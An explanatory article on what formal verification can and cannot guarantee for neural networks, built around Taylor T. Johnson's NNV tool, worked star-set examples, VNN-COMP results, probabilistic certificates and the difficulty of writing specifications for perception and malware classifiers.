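# Taylor T. Johnson on what formal verification can guarantee for systems that use neural networks

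## What a proof about a neural network says

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a model of a system satisfies a precise specification, or finding a case where it does not. Over the past decade or so, researchers have extended it to neural networks, functions whose many numerical parameters come from training on data rather than from a programmer. Much of the demand comes from cyber-physical systems, in which software controls a physical process, as in a car, an aircraft or a medical device. These systems increasingly contain learning-enabled components, which get their behaviour from data, usually through a neural network. A wrong output from one of these components can cause a physical action, such as turning a wheel or closing a valve.

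Taylor T. Johnson, an associate professor of computer science at Vanderbilt University, worked on physical machines before neural networks. His 2013 doctorate at the University of Illinois dealt with the safety of hybrid automata, which are models that combine discrete modes, such as a heater being on or off, with quantities that change continuously according to differential equations. In the slides of a workshop talk, *Neural Network Verification in Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems (CPS)*, Johnson (2024) dates his work on machine learning to about 2016. He and his students and colleagues build NNV, an open-source verification tool for MATLAB. Tran, Yang and colleagues (2020) described its first version in *NNV*, with Johnson as the last of eight authors. He also co-founded VNN-COMP, a yearly competition between tools that verify neural networks, and AINNCS, a category for networks that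 control models of physical systems, in the competition ARCH-COMP.

Johnson has a stake in how people judge this research. According to his October 2025 CV, the projects he has led or shared in since 2013 have had about $34.5 million in funding, some $4.5 million of it with him as a principal investigator. The sponsors include the US defence research agency DARPA, the research offices of the Air Force and the Navy, the National Security Agency, the National Science Foundation, Toyota, and MathWorks, which sells MATLAB. According to the abstract of his 2025 Liverpool seminar, *Neural Network Verification for Formally Verifying Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, NNV was developed partly in two DARPA projects. Since December 2017 he has also been founder and chief technology officer of Verivital LLC, which commercialises the group's verification results and consults on them. NNV's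 code is public, so others can rerun its proofs whatever his interests are, but those interests matter more when he judges what the proofs are worth.

### The problem as Johnson states it

In *Let’s Talk AI with Taylor T. Johnson* (2025), an interview with Barbara Steffen, he sums up the task in a sentence: there is a model, say a neural network, there is a specification of what it should do, and the verifier tries to confirm that it does just that. His 2024 slides give the mathematical form. A network is a function M that turns a list of n numbers into a list of m numbers. X is a set of inputs, and M(X) is the reachable set, meaning every output that M can produce from an input in X. S is a set of forbidden outputs. The property holds if

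M(X) ∩ S = ∅,

that is, if no output the network can produce from X is a forbidden one. For an image classifier, X might contain every image that differs from one photograph by a barely visible amount, and S every output that would change the label.

If the two sets overlap, some input x in X has a forbidden output M(x), and that input is a counterexample. The property therefore holds exactly when no counterexample exists. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) notes that verifiers in practice mostly search for a counterexample and prove the property by showing that there is none.

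A test, by contrast, runs the network on one input. There are infinitely many numbers even between −1 and 1, so any series of tests leaves nearly all of X untried. Johnson's slides cite the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's observation that testing can reveal bugs but can never show that there are none. They also illustrate the difference with two plots of the outputs of a small network with three inputs, two outputs and 49 hidden neurons, where each input coordinate lies between −1 and 1. One plot shows the outputs for 8,000 random inputs as dots. The other shows the reachable set as a union of 1,250 polytopes, which are convex shapes with flat sides, and this union contains every possible output.

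A finite calculation can cover infinitely many inputs because a few inequalities can describe a whole polytope. A verifier can work out what a layer of the network does to that polytope without testing each point in it.

### A network with two neurons

The following network is an illustration, small enough to check by hand, and does not come from Johnson's papers. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each anywhere between −1 and 1, and one output y:

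- z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and h₁ = max(0, z₁)
- z₂ = x₁ − x₂ and h₂ = max(0, z₂)
- y = h₁ + h₂

The function max(0, z), known as ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Suppose the specification forbids outputs of 3.5 or more.

An exact calculation has four cases to check, because each of the two ReLUs either passes its input through or returns zero. If both pass their inputs through, y = z₁ + z₂ = 2x₁, which is at most 2. If only one does, y is either x₁ + x₂ or x₁ − x₂, and both are also at most 2. If neither does, y = 0. The input (1, 0) gives h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 1, so the network does produce the value 2. The reachable set is every number from 0 to 2, and the network is safe.

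**Intervals.** The method that needs the least computation tracks only a lowest and a highest value for each quantity. Both z₁ and z₂ lie between −2 and 2, so h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 2, and y lies between 0 and 4. The network can't actually output 4, because z₁ = 2 requires x₂ = 1 while z₂ = 2 requires x₂ = −1. Interval arithmetic misses this because it doesn't track how z₁ and z₂ are related. The range it computes overlaps the forbidden region, so it can't determine whether the network's output ever enters that region.

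**Star sets.** NNV's main data structure keeps the connection. In the definition that Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *NNV3*, give for the tool's latest version, a star set consists of a centre c, directions v₁ to vₘ, and linear constraints Pα ≤ q on the weights α₁ to αₘ. It contains every point

x = c + α₁v₁ + … + αₘvₘ

whose weights satisfy the constraints. For the two-neuron network, the input star has its centre at (0, 0), the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and weights between −1 and 1.

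The linear part of a layer is easy to compute. It multiplies the star's centre and directions by the layer's weights, adds the layer's constant terms to the centre, and leaves the constraints unchanged (Antal, Masara and Ábrahám, 2023, *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation*). Here the directions become (1, 1) and (1, −1), and the new star is a diamond in the plane of z₁ and z₂, with corners at (2, 0), (0, 2), (−2, 0) and (0, −2). It does not contain the point (2, 2) that spoiled the interval calculation, because z₁ and z₂ still depend on the same two weights on the directions.

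ReLU is harder because it bends the set. The exact method cuts the star along z₁ = 0, sets z₁ to zero in the negative half, leaves the positive half unchanged, and then does the same for z₂. This reproduces the four cases above. A cut can double the number of stars, and Antal and colleagues point out that this number grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

To avoid the cut, *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* (2020), which Johnson co-wrote, adds one new variable for the neuron's output and encloses the bent line of the ReLU in a triangle. If z runs from l to u, with l negative and u positive, the sides of the triangle are

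h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, and h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

With l = −2 and u = 2, the last of these becomes h ≤ z/2 + 1. Adding the bounds for the two neurons gives

y ≤ (z₁/2 + 1) + (z₂/2 + 1) = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3,

because z₁ + z₂ = 2x₁. The limit of 3 is below 3.5, so this method also proves safety, and it does so with a single star.

The method gives 3 instead of the true maximum of 2 because it encloses each neuron separately. At the input (1, 0), the triangles allow h₁ and h₂ to be 1.5 each, while the real network gives 1 each. Antal and colleagues note that, for a single neuron, no set of linear constraints that keeps the shape convex could be tighter.

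### Safe, unsafe and unknown

Moving the limit shows how the methods differ. The table gives the verdict each one reaches from its computed set alone.

| Method | Range found for y | Forbidden: 3.5 or more | Forbidden: 2.5 or more | Forbidden: 1.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact star sets | 0 to 2 | safe | safe | unsafe |
| Star sets with triangles | 0 to 3 | safe | unknown | unknown |
| Intervals | 0 to 4 | unknown | unknown | unknown |

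The ranges 0 to 3 and 0 to 4 are over-approximations, which are simpler sets that contain the whole reachable set and possibly points that cannot occur. If an over-approximation does not overlap the forbidden region, neither does the reachable set inside it. All the methods in the table are therefore sound, meaning they never report a false property as proved.

An overlap between the computed set and the forbidden values doesn't show whether the network is safe. With the limit at 2.5, the triangle method finds a stretch of forbidden values between 2.5 and 3. None of them can occur, but we can't tell that from the computed set, so the answer has to be "unknown". With the limit at 1.5, the answer is also "unknown", even though the network does break the rule. The exact method settles both cases. It is complete as well as sound, which means that, given enough time, it always proves or refutes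 the property.

NNV offers both exact and over-approximate solvers. According to Tran and colleagues, the exact solver returns "safe" or "unsafe", and when the result is "unsafe" it can also supply the complete set of inputs that violate the property. The over-approximate solvers return "safe" or "unknown". If the result is "unknown", the tool runs simulations to look for a counterexample. If it finds one, it changes the result to "unsafe"; otherwise the result stays "unknown".

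The simulations are ordinary testing, so they can miss rare violations. In the two-neuron network with the limit at 1.5, about 14% of the input square violates the specification, and a few random inputs will almost certainly hit that part. With the limit at 1.999, the violating share falls to about 0.025%, and a thousand random inputs would miss it roughly 78% of the time. The exact method refutes the property in both cases with the same four pieces.

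The user can also choose how loose the over-approximation is. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026), which uses NNV, describes a relaxed method with an adjustable parameter. When the parameter is zero, the method is the same as the triangle method. Higher values permit a looser set that still contains the tighter ones. In *Neural Network Verification for Robustness of Malware Classifiers*, Johnson (2024) says that one often over-approximates so that the method scales, and then has to worry about precision.

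### What the guarantee depends on

A proof of this kind holds without exception, but only for the model, the input set and the specification that went into it.

The proof that y stays below 3.5 covers only the input set X, in which inputs lie between −1 and 1. For the input (1.75, 0), the same network outputs exactly 3.5, a forbidden value. The proof is still correct, because that input is outside X. Anyone who relies on the proof needs a separate reason to believe that the inputs in operation will stay inside X.

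The proof also depends on the model, because it concerns a mathematical function but the device runs a program. Suppose the limit were 2.01. The exact method would still prove safety. But if the program's rounding raised the two weights in y = h₁ + h₂ from 1 to 1.01, the input (1, 0) would produce 2.02, which is over the limit. Such differences are common because engineers often compress networks to fit small processors. Tumlin, Johnson and colleagues can bound the effect of rounded weights with the tool NNV3, but they say it does not yet model the fixed-point arithmetic of these processors. When a proof also covers the machine that the network controls, it also depends on how accurately the machine is modeled. In a 2020 case study by Tran and colleagues, a cruise controller that was safe from some starting speeds under a simplified vehicle model was unsafe from all of them under a model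 with a small friction term.

The calculation also doesn't explain why the specification should set the limit at 3.5. If y were a braking command and the danger began at 1.8, the proof would be valid but of little use. In the interview, Johnson says that defining what an AI system should do is one of the field's practical difficulties. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026), which Johnson co-wrote with 13 others, adds that a verified property of a model gives practical assurance only when someone has connected it to the requirements of the system around it.

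Johnson, the sole author, presented *Is Neural Network Verification Useful and What Is Next?* in September 2025 at the Allerton Conference, an annual meeting on communication, control and computing. The abstract begins with the same three elements: a model, a specification and a proof. Johnson writes that the field has made significant progress over the past decade or so. The first advance he lists is scalability, in the size of both the networks and the specifications. He asks whether this progress is useful so far, and promises a critical view of the results' strengths and weaknesses, an account of where verification is and is not useful, and suggestions for what to study next. The abstract does not include his judgements on these points.

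## How large a network can be verified

Exact analysis becomes computationally demanding because each ReLU can split a set in two, and every later layer then has to process both pieces. Johnson illustrates this with the 49-neuron network from his slides, which has 7 layers of 7 neurons. Each neuron is either on or off, so there are 2⁴⁹, or about 563 trillion, conceivable patterns. The exact output has only 1,250 polytopes, so almost none of those patterns occur.

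Part of the reason is that the network has only three inputs. Each first-layer neuron switches on or off along a plane, and seven planes cut three-dimensional space into at most 64 regions, so at most 64 of the 128 possible on-off patterns can occur. The number of inputs restricts the patterns much less for images. Even a 28-by-28-pixel greyscale image has 784 inputs, so hundreds of first-layer neurons can switch in every combination if the input set is large enough.

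The exact method can run out of time even on networks with 300 neurons. The 45 ACAS Xu networks, which advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, each have five inputs and 300 neurons. Tumlin and colleagues, with Johnson as last author, gave NNV3 15 minutes for each of 20 checks of one ACAS Xu property. The exact solver settled 11 and ran out of time on the other 9. The over-approximate solver settled 13, taking 0.7 seconds per check on average, and returned "unknown" for the other 7.

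Johnson's slides describe the problem as NP-complete for ReLU networks. Roughly, a proposed counterexample is quick to check, but a method that always found one quickly would also quickly solve many other hard search problems. One of these is deciding whether any assignment of true and false makes a logic formula true. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that encodes such formulas as ReLU networks, so a tool that verifies the network has also solved the formula. NP-completeness does not prove that verification needs exponential time, since whether P equals NP is open. The Exponential Time Hypothesis said that a standard form of this logic problem does need exponential time, but OpenAI's AI refuted it with a machine-checked proof in October 2026, as Lance Fortnow reported that month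 in *The Exponential Time Refutation*.

### Ten times larger every year?

In his June 2024 slides, Johnson says that the number of neurons in networks that can be verified has grown about tenfold a year since about 2017, "up to hundreds of millions of neurons", and refers to the VNN-COMP reports. The natural starting point is ACAS Xu in 2017, when some checks took days and others never finished. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons, and tenfold yearly growth from there gives 300 million after six years. Johnson's growth rate and final size are therefore consistent with each other, but they match the competition reports less well.

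Ladner, Johnson and seven colleagues measure network size in parameters (the numbers set during training) rather than neurons. The largest network they list for 2026 is VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Adding up its layers gives only about 13.6 million ReLU neurons. Johnson's "hundreds of millions" looks like a count of parameters, and even then it is high.

An increase from 300 neurons to 13.6 million is still a factor of about 45,000. But Johnson and three co-authors had already analysed VGG16 in 2020, in *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars*, and the largest network in the competition is still the one in a VGG16 benchmark from 2022. Size therefore grew more than tenfold a year at first and then stopped growing, at least in the competition.

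The competition also shows how much the tools can settle within a fixed time. Each instance has a network, a specification and a time limit, and the limits for a benchmark can total at most six hours. An ACAS Xu instance gets 116 seconds, and a VGG16 instance about 20 minutes on average. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. Johnson helps to write the reports and also enters NNV, but the organisers run every tool themselves on rented cloud machines of equal cost. The 2025 places below come from *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), which ranked seven tools. In 2026 there were 13 tools.

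| Tool | Place in 2025 | Place in 2026 | Instances solved in 2026, of 3,373 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 1 | 3,164 (94%) |
| Vibecheck | not entered | 2 | 3,108 (92%) |
| PyRAT | 3 | 3 | 2,679 (79%) |
| NeuralSAT | 2 | 4 | 2,637 (78%) |
| NNV | 5 | 5 | 1,991 (59%) |
| SuperSimple | not entered | 9 | 1,551 (46%) |

α,β-CROWN computes bounds on graphics processors and splits cases only where the bounds are too loose. Vibecheck is new: a team at Stony Brook University built it in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code. NNV does its star-set calculations on ordinary processors.

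A score of 94% is weak evidence about networks in general, because the teams propose the benchmarks and vote on which ones count. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool that searches for a counterexample, computes bounds once and stops if they don't suffice, still solved almost half the instances. Other benchmarks are harder than a random sample because their makers removed the easy instances. One set of 60 instances, from image classifiers trained to be provably robust, was selected to include 36 that α,β-CROWN had either failed to solve or needed more than 100 seconds for. The winner solved 38 of the 60, and NNV solved 3.

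The tools also make mistakes. In 2026 the organisers penalised NeuralSAT 94 times and α,β-CROWN once for wrong answers or missing counterexamples. They never penalised NNV. Even when a method is sound, the program that implements it can have bugs, so the organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

### What the neuron count leaves out

On the same slide, Johnson also lists the "volume" of the input set, the types of layer in the network, and the balance between precision and scale as continuing problems. The 2026 results support his view that size isn't the only difficulty.

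| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Solved by α,β-CROWN | Solved by NNV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone stability | 275 | 6 | 80 of 80 | 9 of 80 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 | 177 of 186 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | 36 of 45 | 0 of 45 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 | 20 of 32 |
| VGG16 | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 18 of 18 | 0 of 18 |

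The smallest network in the table, with 275 parameters, is among the hardest for NNV. The task is to show that a controller keeps a simulated drone stable throughout a region of states, and NNV found nine counterexamples and no proofs. The lattice networks can be more than 200,000 times larger, but they have two inputs and mostly zero weights, and NNV solved well over half of their instances. The traffic-sign networks restrict weights or signals to −1 and +1. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of their 45 instances, and no tool proved any of the other nine.

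The size of network that can be verified depends heavily on the volume of the input set, as VGG16 shows. On one slide, Johnson asks whether VGG16 is robust when the input is the original image plus *a* times a noise image, with *a* at most 2 × 10⁻⁸. The noise comes from an algorithm that searches for misclassified images. Even if the noise image changed a pixel by all 255 brightness levels, multiplying it by *a* would reduce the change to at most about five millionths of one level, while an ordinary digital photograph stores only whole levels. Because only *a* varies, the input set is a short line in a space of 150,528 dimensions. According to the 2020 paper's abstract, NNV verifies VGG networks for "a small set of input states".

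The competition's VGG16 instances allow changes to anywhere from one pixel to all of them, and α,β-CROWN solved all 18, which is an advance on that example. But input sets in the competition can be tiny. A benchmark for indoor robots, with networks of up to 7.4 million parameters, covers camera movements of, for example, a hundredth of a millimetre.

**Layer types.** A max-pooling layer keeps the largest value in each small block of pixels. If each of the four pixels in a block could be the largest, the exact method may have to split the set four ways for that block alone. The 2020 paper estimates that just finding the exact range of every value in one large layer would take about 10 hours, at a hundredth of a second per calculation. NNV therefore starts with a rough estimate and does the exact calculation only where several pixels could still be the largest.

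Johnson advises designing networks to be easier to verify by using mostly ReLUs and putting as few ReLU layers in a row as possible. He writes that many tools cannot handle other activation functions, and that scalability is much worse with max pooling or smooth functions such as tanh. He has seen newcomers apply the tools blindly, which often fails, and recommends working with the teams that develop them.

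Training can also make a network easier to verify, but it lowers the network's accuracy. One of the competition's robustly trained classifiers for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, was trained to withstand changes of 2/255 of the brightness range. It classifies 83.5% of test images correctly. Its certified robust accuracy, the share of test images that it classifies correctly and that α,β-CROWN also proves robust to such changes, is 66.0%. For a network trained to withstand changes of 8/255, the two figures fall to 57.2% and 35.5%. Training a network to be verifiable is sound advice for someone designing a new one, but it doesn't help anyone who has to verify an existing one.

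### Unknown as the price of speed

Over-approximation avoids the splitting but leaves more properties undecided. Tumlin and colleagues tested a classifier of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, with five hidden layers of 256 to 1,024 neurons. They let every weight in one layer vary by up to 0.2% of that layer's weight range, which is about the error from rounding weights to 8 bits. NNV3 proved that the classification stayed correct for 69 of 100 test images, compared with 13 for an earlier method, Certificated-Robust. Each method returned "unknown" for the images it could not verify.

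That is a large gain, but the experiment changed one layer at a time, while rounding a whole network changes every layer. According to Tumlin and colleagues, having wide layers or changing several layers greatly increases the dimension of the star sets and slows the calculation.

### Guarantees from samples

For networks beyond the reach of these methods, NNV3 offers probabilistic verification. It runs the network on random samples and derives a guarantee that holds with a stated probability under stated assumptions. The technique behind it is conformal inference. Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*, with Johnson as last author, apply it to image segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel. For one image and one set of allowed changes, their method works like this:

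1. Choose a probability distribution over the allowed changes. Draw 4,000 changed images from it, run the network on them, and enclose the outputs in a convex shape.
2. Draw 8,000 fresh images from the same distribution, called the calibration set. Give each a score for how far the network's output lies outside the shape.
3. Sort the scores and take the second largest as the threshold.
4. Enlarge the shape by that threshold, and check the enlarged shape against the specification as if it were the reachable set.

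To see why this gives a guarantee, let L be the score that exactly 0.1% of all inputs from the distribution exceed. The threshold is too low only if it lies below L, and that requires at most one of the 8,000 calibration images to score above L. The probability of such an unlucky batch is

0.999⁸⁰⁰⁰ + 8,000 × 0.001 × 0.999⁷⁹⁹⁹ ≈ 0.003.

So with 99.7% confidence that the calibration set was not misleading, at least 99.9% of new inputs from the same distribution have outputs inside the enlarged shape. This share is called the coverage, and NNV3 uses 9,230 samples to reach 99.9% for both coverage and confidence.

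The amount of computation depends mainly on how long the network takes to run, not on how many of its ReLUs could split a set. The guarantee also covers all pixels together. A street scene of 720 by 960 pixels has 691,200 pixels. If each had its own certificate with a 0.1% chance of error, those chances could add up to far more than 100%, and the combined certificates would guarantee nothing.

Hashemi and colleagues tested three networks with 5.5 to 14.8 million parameters, on chest X-rays, medical scans and street scenes, at 99.9% coverage. Average times ranged from 5.6 to 18.3 minutes. A simpler version of the method, with 99% coverage from 921 samples, took 3.5 minutes on a network with 65.9 million parameters. The group's previous method, which trained a small ReLU network to imitate the large one and used NNV to compute the small network's reachable set, ran out of time or memory on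 these tests. Tumlin and colleagues applied NNV3's sampling mode to TinyYOLO, a network that detects objects in images. They report that three properties held, in about two minutes each, but they chose only three of the benchmark's 72 instances and describe the test as a feasibility demonstration.

These results are not proofs in the sense used so far. Tumlin and colleagues state that the enlarged shape is not an over-approximation and may omit the outputs of some inputs. With 99.9% coverage, the outputs of up to one input in a thousand can fall outside the shape, and these may include the forbidden outputs. In the two-neuron example with the limit at 1.999, only 0.025% of inputs break the rule, so a guarantee of this kind could hold even though the network violates the rule.

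The guarantee also assumes that inputs in operation follow the distribution that the engineer sampled. This assumption can fail, because an attacker searches for changes that cause errors instead of drawing them at random, and a dirty lens has its own distribution. The result is closer to a well-designed test with a known error rate than to verification by a star-set proof. NNV can use this mode in the competition, so some of the 1,028 properties that it reported as holding in 2026 may have only a probabilistic guarantee.

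### The distance to foundation models

Large foundation models, the general-purpose models behind chatbots, are far outside this range. Most are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to relate the parts of an input to one another. NNV3 does not yet support attention or networks that generate output one piece at a time, though Tumlin and colleagues say work on transformers has started.

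Other tools handle transformers, but very small ones. The 2026 competition had a benchmark with two image-classifying transformers of 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. Its makers cut the number of layers and attention heads and replaced one kind of layer to make verification easier. Each instance allowed changes of 1/255 to a small photograph. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 instances within the limit of 100 seconds each. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200. ACT's result needs some caution because the organisers penalised it ten times on other benchmarks, and this benchmark leaves out most instances with counterexamples, so it would rarely expose a false proof. OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, over two million times as many as these transformers.

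The competition's language benchmark avoids the problem of size by leaving the language model out of the verification. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the tools then verify a classifier with about 4,000 parameters that reads 30 numbers per sentence. The proof doesn't cover whether the language model represented the sentence correctly. Sampling could in principle handle much larger models because it only needs to run them, but the prompts would have to come from a distribution that resembles real use. In an October 2026 paper, Johnson and 13 co-authors instead propose verifying the system around a foundation model.

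## Writing down what a perception network should do

In his June 2024 slides, Johnson calls specification the "major open challenge" of the field and adds that it needs domain-specific approaches. In his February 2024 slides, he lists the environment a system perceives among the things that are "difficult to specify". Each point is a single line on a slide, with no argument given there.

For a network that must find pedestrians in camera images, the forbidden output is simply "no pedestrian". But the input set X would have to contain every image that shows a pedestrian, and nobody knows how to write that as a condition on pixel values. Such a condition would itself be a pedestrian detector, so anyone who had it would hardly need the network. Zheng and colleagues, including Johnson, note that safety requirements concern objects, their positions and how they change over time, rather than pixels.

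The ACAS Xu networks for aircraft don't have this problem. Their five inputs are measurements such as the distance and angle to another aircraft, and the system's designers could state what they wanted. For example, if the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, the network must not advise "clear of conflict". They can write that rule as an interval for each input and one condition on the output.

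### Local robustness as a substitute

For images, researchers mostly verify a property that doesn't require a definition of a pedestrian. A classifier M is locally robust around an input x, up to a distance ε, if

M(x′) = M(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε.

The expression ‖x′ − x‖∞ is the largest change in any single pixel. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, then ε = 1/255 lets all the pixels change at once, each independently becoming lighter or darker by up to one brightness level of an ordinary digital image.

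A classifier of handwritten digits computes ten scores and picks the digit with the highest. In Johnson's simple test, the network is robust if the correct digit's lowest score over the whole reachable set exceeds the highest score of every other digit. A network that fails this test may still be robust, because the ranges of the scores can overlap even when the correct digit scores highest on every input.

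Repeating the proof for each test input gives the figure already quoted for the CIFAR-10 classifiers:

certified robust accuracy = (test inputs classified correctly and proved locally robust) / (all test inputs).

Johnson describes this as current best practice and gives the example of a digit classifier that is 99% accurate and 95% robust at ε = 4/255. The robustness figure can never exceed the accuracy. It can be lower than the true share of robust inputs, because "unknown" results and timeouts count against the network.

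The property is popular because it is precise and easy to generate for any classifier, but it covers little of what an engineer would want to know about a perception network. The proofs hold only in small boxes around the test images. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025), a position paper with Johnson as one of 11 authors, explains why. The inputs that matter are those the network will meet in operation, but in most cases that set has no mathematical definition, so researchers usually use small regions around known data points instead.

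Local robustness also doesn't rule out consistent errors. A network that outputs "no pedestrian" for every image is locally robust around every image. Certified robust accuracy would reveal this failure because it also requires the correct label, but it wouldn't reveal that a network misses everyone in a wheelchair if the test set has no pictures of wheelchairs.

Weather and viewpoint are a further difficulty because they change pixels by far more than the usual bounds. Blending 10% white into an image, as a light fog might, brightens a black pixel by about 25/255. Moving the camera enough to shift the picture by one pixel can turn a dark pixel at the edge of a lane marking almost white.

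Raising ε helps only up to a point. At ε = 0.5, the box around every image contains the same plain grey image. A classifier that gives two images different labels can't be robust around both at that distance, because the grey image would need both labels.

Some of these changes have better descriptions. The blend with white is a straight line from the original image towards a white one, and a star set with a single direction represents it exactly. Real fog is harder to describe because its effect increases with distance, so the engineer also needs the depth of every pixel. A new viewpoint can reveal objects that the original image doesn't contain. Each kind of change therefore needs its own model, which fits Johnson's remark about domain-specific approaches.

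### Small changes to malware

A study of malware classifiers shows how researchers use certified robust accuracy and how its meaning depends on the domain. In *Case Study* (2024), Robinette, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, with Johnson as last author, verified networks that sort malware into families. The Malimg dataset has 9,339 malware programs from 25 families, each stored as a greyscale image with one pixel per byte. The researchers resized the images to 64 by 64 pixels and trained three classifiers. One is linear, with no hidden layer, and the other two add a convolutional layer of size 4 or 16. The classifiers were 98 to 99% accurate on 935 test images.

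For verification, the researchers selected five pictures from each family, 125 in all, and let every pixel change by up to 1/255, 2/255 or 3/255. NNV first tried 500 random changes to each picture. If none altered the classification, it computed a loose over-approximation, then a tighter one if the loose one was inconclusive. The researchers ran the same tasks with nnenum, another verifier that uses star sets. The table gives certified robust accuracy and average time per picture.

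| Classifier | Tool | 1/255 | 2/255 | 3/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | NNV | 85%, 0.8 s | 83%, 0.9 s | 79%, 0.9 s |
| Linear | nnenum | 90%, 3.6 s | 86%, 3.6 s | 82%, 3.7 s |
| Layer of size 4 | NNV | 89%, 18 s | 76%, 42 s | 62%, 82 s |
| Layer of size 4 | nnenum | 94%, 12 s | 80%, 11 s | 66%, 11 s |
| Layer of size 16 | NNV | 88%, 85 s | 82%, 210 s | 67%, 710 s |
| Layer of size 16 | nnenum | 90%, 39 s | 86%, 44 s | 64%, 43 s |

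For the largest classifier, NNV's average time per picture rose from 85 to 710 seconds, or about 25 hours for all 125 pictures, while the share it could certify fell from 88% to 67%. Robinette and colleagues report that larger models caused timeouts, which lower the score, so part of that fall comes from the tool. The linear classifier has no ReLUs to over-approximate, so the gap of three to five points between the two tools on that classifier must have another cause.

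Results also varied widely between families, which the averages don't show. At 2/255, NNV certified none of the pictures from the families Autorun.K and Swizzor.gen!I for any of the three classifiers, and an attacker would choose one of these families. It certified all five pictures from Skintrim.N for all three, although that family had only 55 training pictures.

Before the resizing, a change of 1/255 means changing one byte of the program by one. In the machine code of Intel processors, that can turn byte 116, "jump if equal", into byte 117, "jump if not equal", and reverse a decision in the program. Johnson himself raises the objection that the changed pictures may not correspond to valid programs. He replies that some may, and that an attacker who knows what kind of classifier is in use could exploit them.

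The objection matters less for a proof than for a counterexample. A proof that the classification stays the same for every picture in the box also covers the few that are working programs, but a counterexample may be a file that does nothing. The more serious gap is that real attacks can lie outside the box. Appending harmless bytes to a file makes its picture taller, so resizing it to 64 by 64 would shift most of the rows.

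The same study also used a table of 2,381 features per program, such as the number of imported libraries. With changes of up to 0.1% of each feature's range, NNV certified the simplest classifier on 19 of 100 programs when all features could vary, and on 96 when only the continuous and discrete ones could. Robinette and colleagues conclude that choosing meaningful features is important. But the second figure had to be at least as high, because letting fewer features vary gives a smaller input set. Still, the jump from 19 to 96 means the score depends on the choice of input set at least as much as on the network.

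Later work moves closer to what attackers do. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, point out that only specific transformations change malware without breaking it, and build detectors around them. Tumlin and colleagues describe a benchmark for NNV3 with changes such as editing non-executable sections and appending harmless bytes. *Towards Certified Malware Detection* (2026) tests a classifier on programs that rewrite their own code, where it held up better than standard classifiers. That result is empirical, because the classifier's formal guarantee is probabilistic and covers bounded changes to the features.

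### Where requirements are clearer

Some networks outside perception have requirements that an engineer can write down. Johnson's example is a network from the aerospace company Collins that estimates the remaining useful life of equipment. He calls the task simpler than perception, with "clearer specifications". The estimate should decrease monotonically, and it should be continuous, so that a tiny change in the sensor readings can't make it jump. As with perception, the network should also be robust.

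A clear requirement makes a negative result useful. Tumlin and colleagues report that, on 62 properties of the Collins benchmark, NNV3 proved 10, refuted 47 and left 5 undecided, in 0.3 seconds each on average. MathWorks' verification library reached the same totals. Each refutation comes with sensor readings for which the network breaks a rule that an engineer can understand, though these counts don't measure how often the network would fail in service.

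These rules exclude some bad estimators without defining a good one. For example, an estimator that starts at ten years and counts down by one hour every hour is continuous and monotonic, but it is dangerously wrong about a part that will fail tomorrow.

In a DARPA project with Northrop Grumman, Johnson's group verified an image segmentation network that finds pipes on the seabed in sonar images. The group trained it on synthetic data and analysed it on real sonar data. Johnson says they proved that no adversarial change of a certain size existed across the test set. He doesn't give the size and writes that he has to be "a little vague", so outsiders can't judge how strong the result is.

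A robustness specification for segmentation has to define how many pixel labels may change and which ones, a question that doesn't come up when a network gives the whole image a single label. Suppose a chest X-ray has 512 by 512 pixels and shows a round nodule 20 pixels across. The nodule covers about 0.12% of the image, so a network could keep 99.8% of its pixel labels and still lose the nodule completely. A useful specification would have to give those pixels more weight, and that takes medical knowledge. Johnson has a project with medical-imaging researchers at Vanderbilt that aims, among other things, to develop ways of writing specifications for networks that generate medical images. For these networks, attackers are less of a concern than the risk that the images will show structures that aren't in the patient.

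### From the requirement to the running code

Cordeiro and colleagues argue that even when an engineer knows what to require, the available languages make it hard to state the requirement correctly and to connect it to the software that runs.

Most verifiers read properties in a format called VNN-LIB and the network from a separate file. The format can refer to only one network at a time, so it can't express that a compressed network should agree with the original. It also can't express rules about pairs of arbitrary inputs without special tooling. It has no compact notation for images, so the one-line formula for local robustness becomes a couple of thousand lines for a single small picture. The user also has to describe a violation of the property rather than the property itself. VNN-LIB has no formal definition of what its expressions mean, so it's difficult to check that a file matches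 what its author intended.

Two newer languages, CAISAR and Vehicle, remove much of this trouble by letting users define a property once, connect it to a dataset and compile it into the low-level format.

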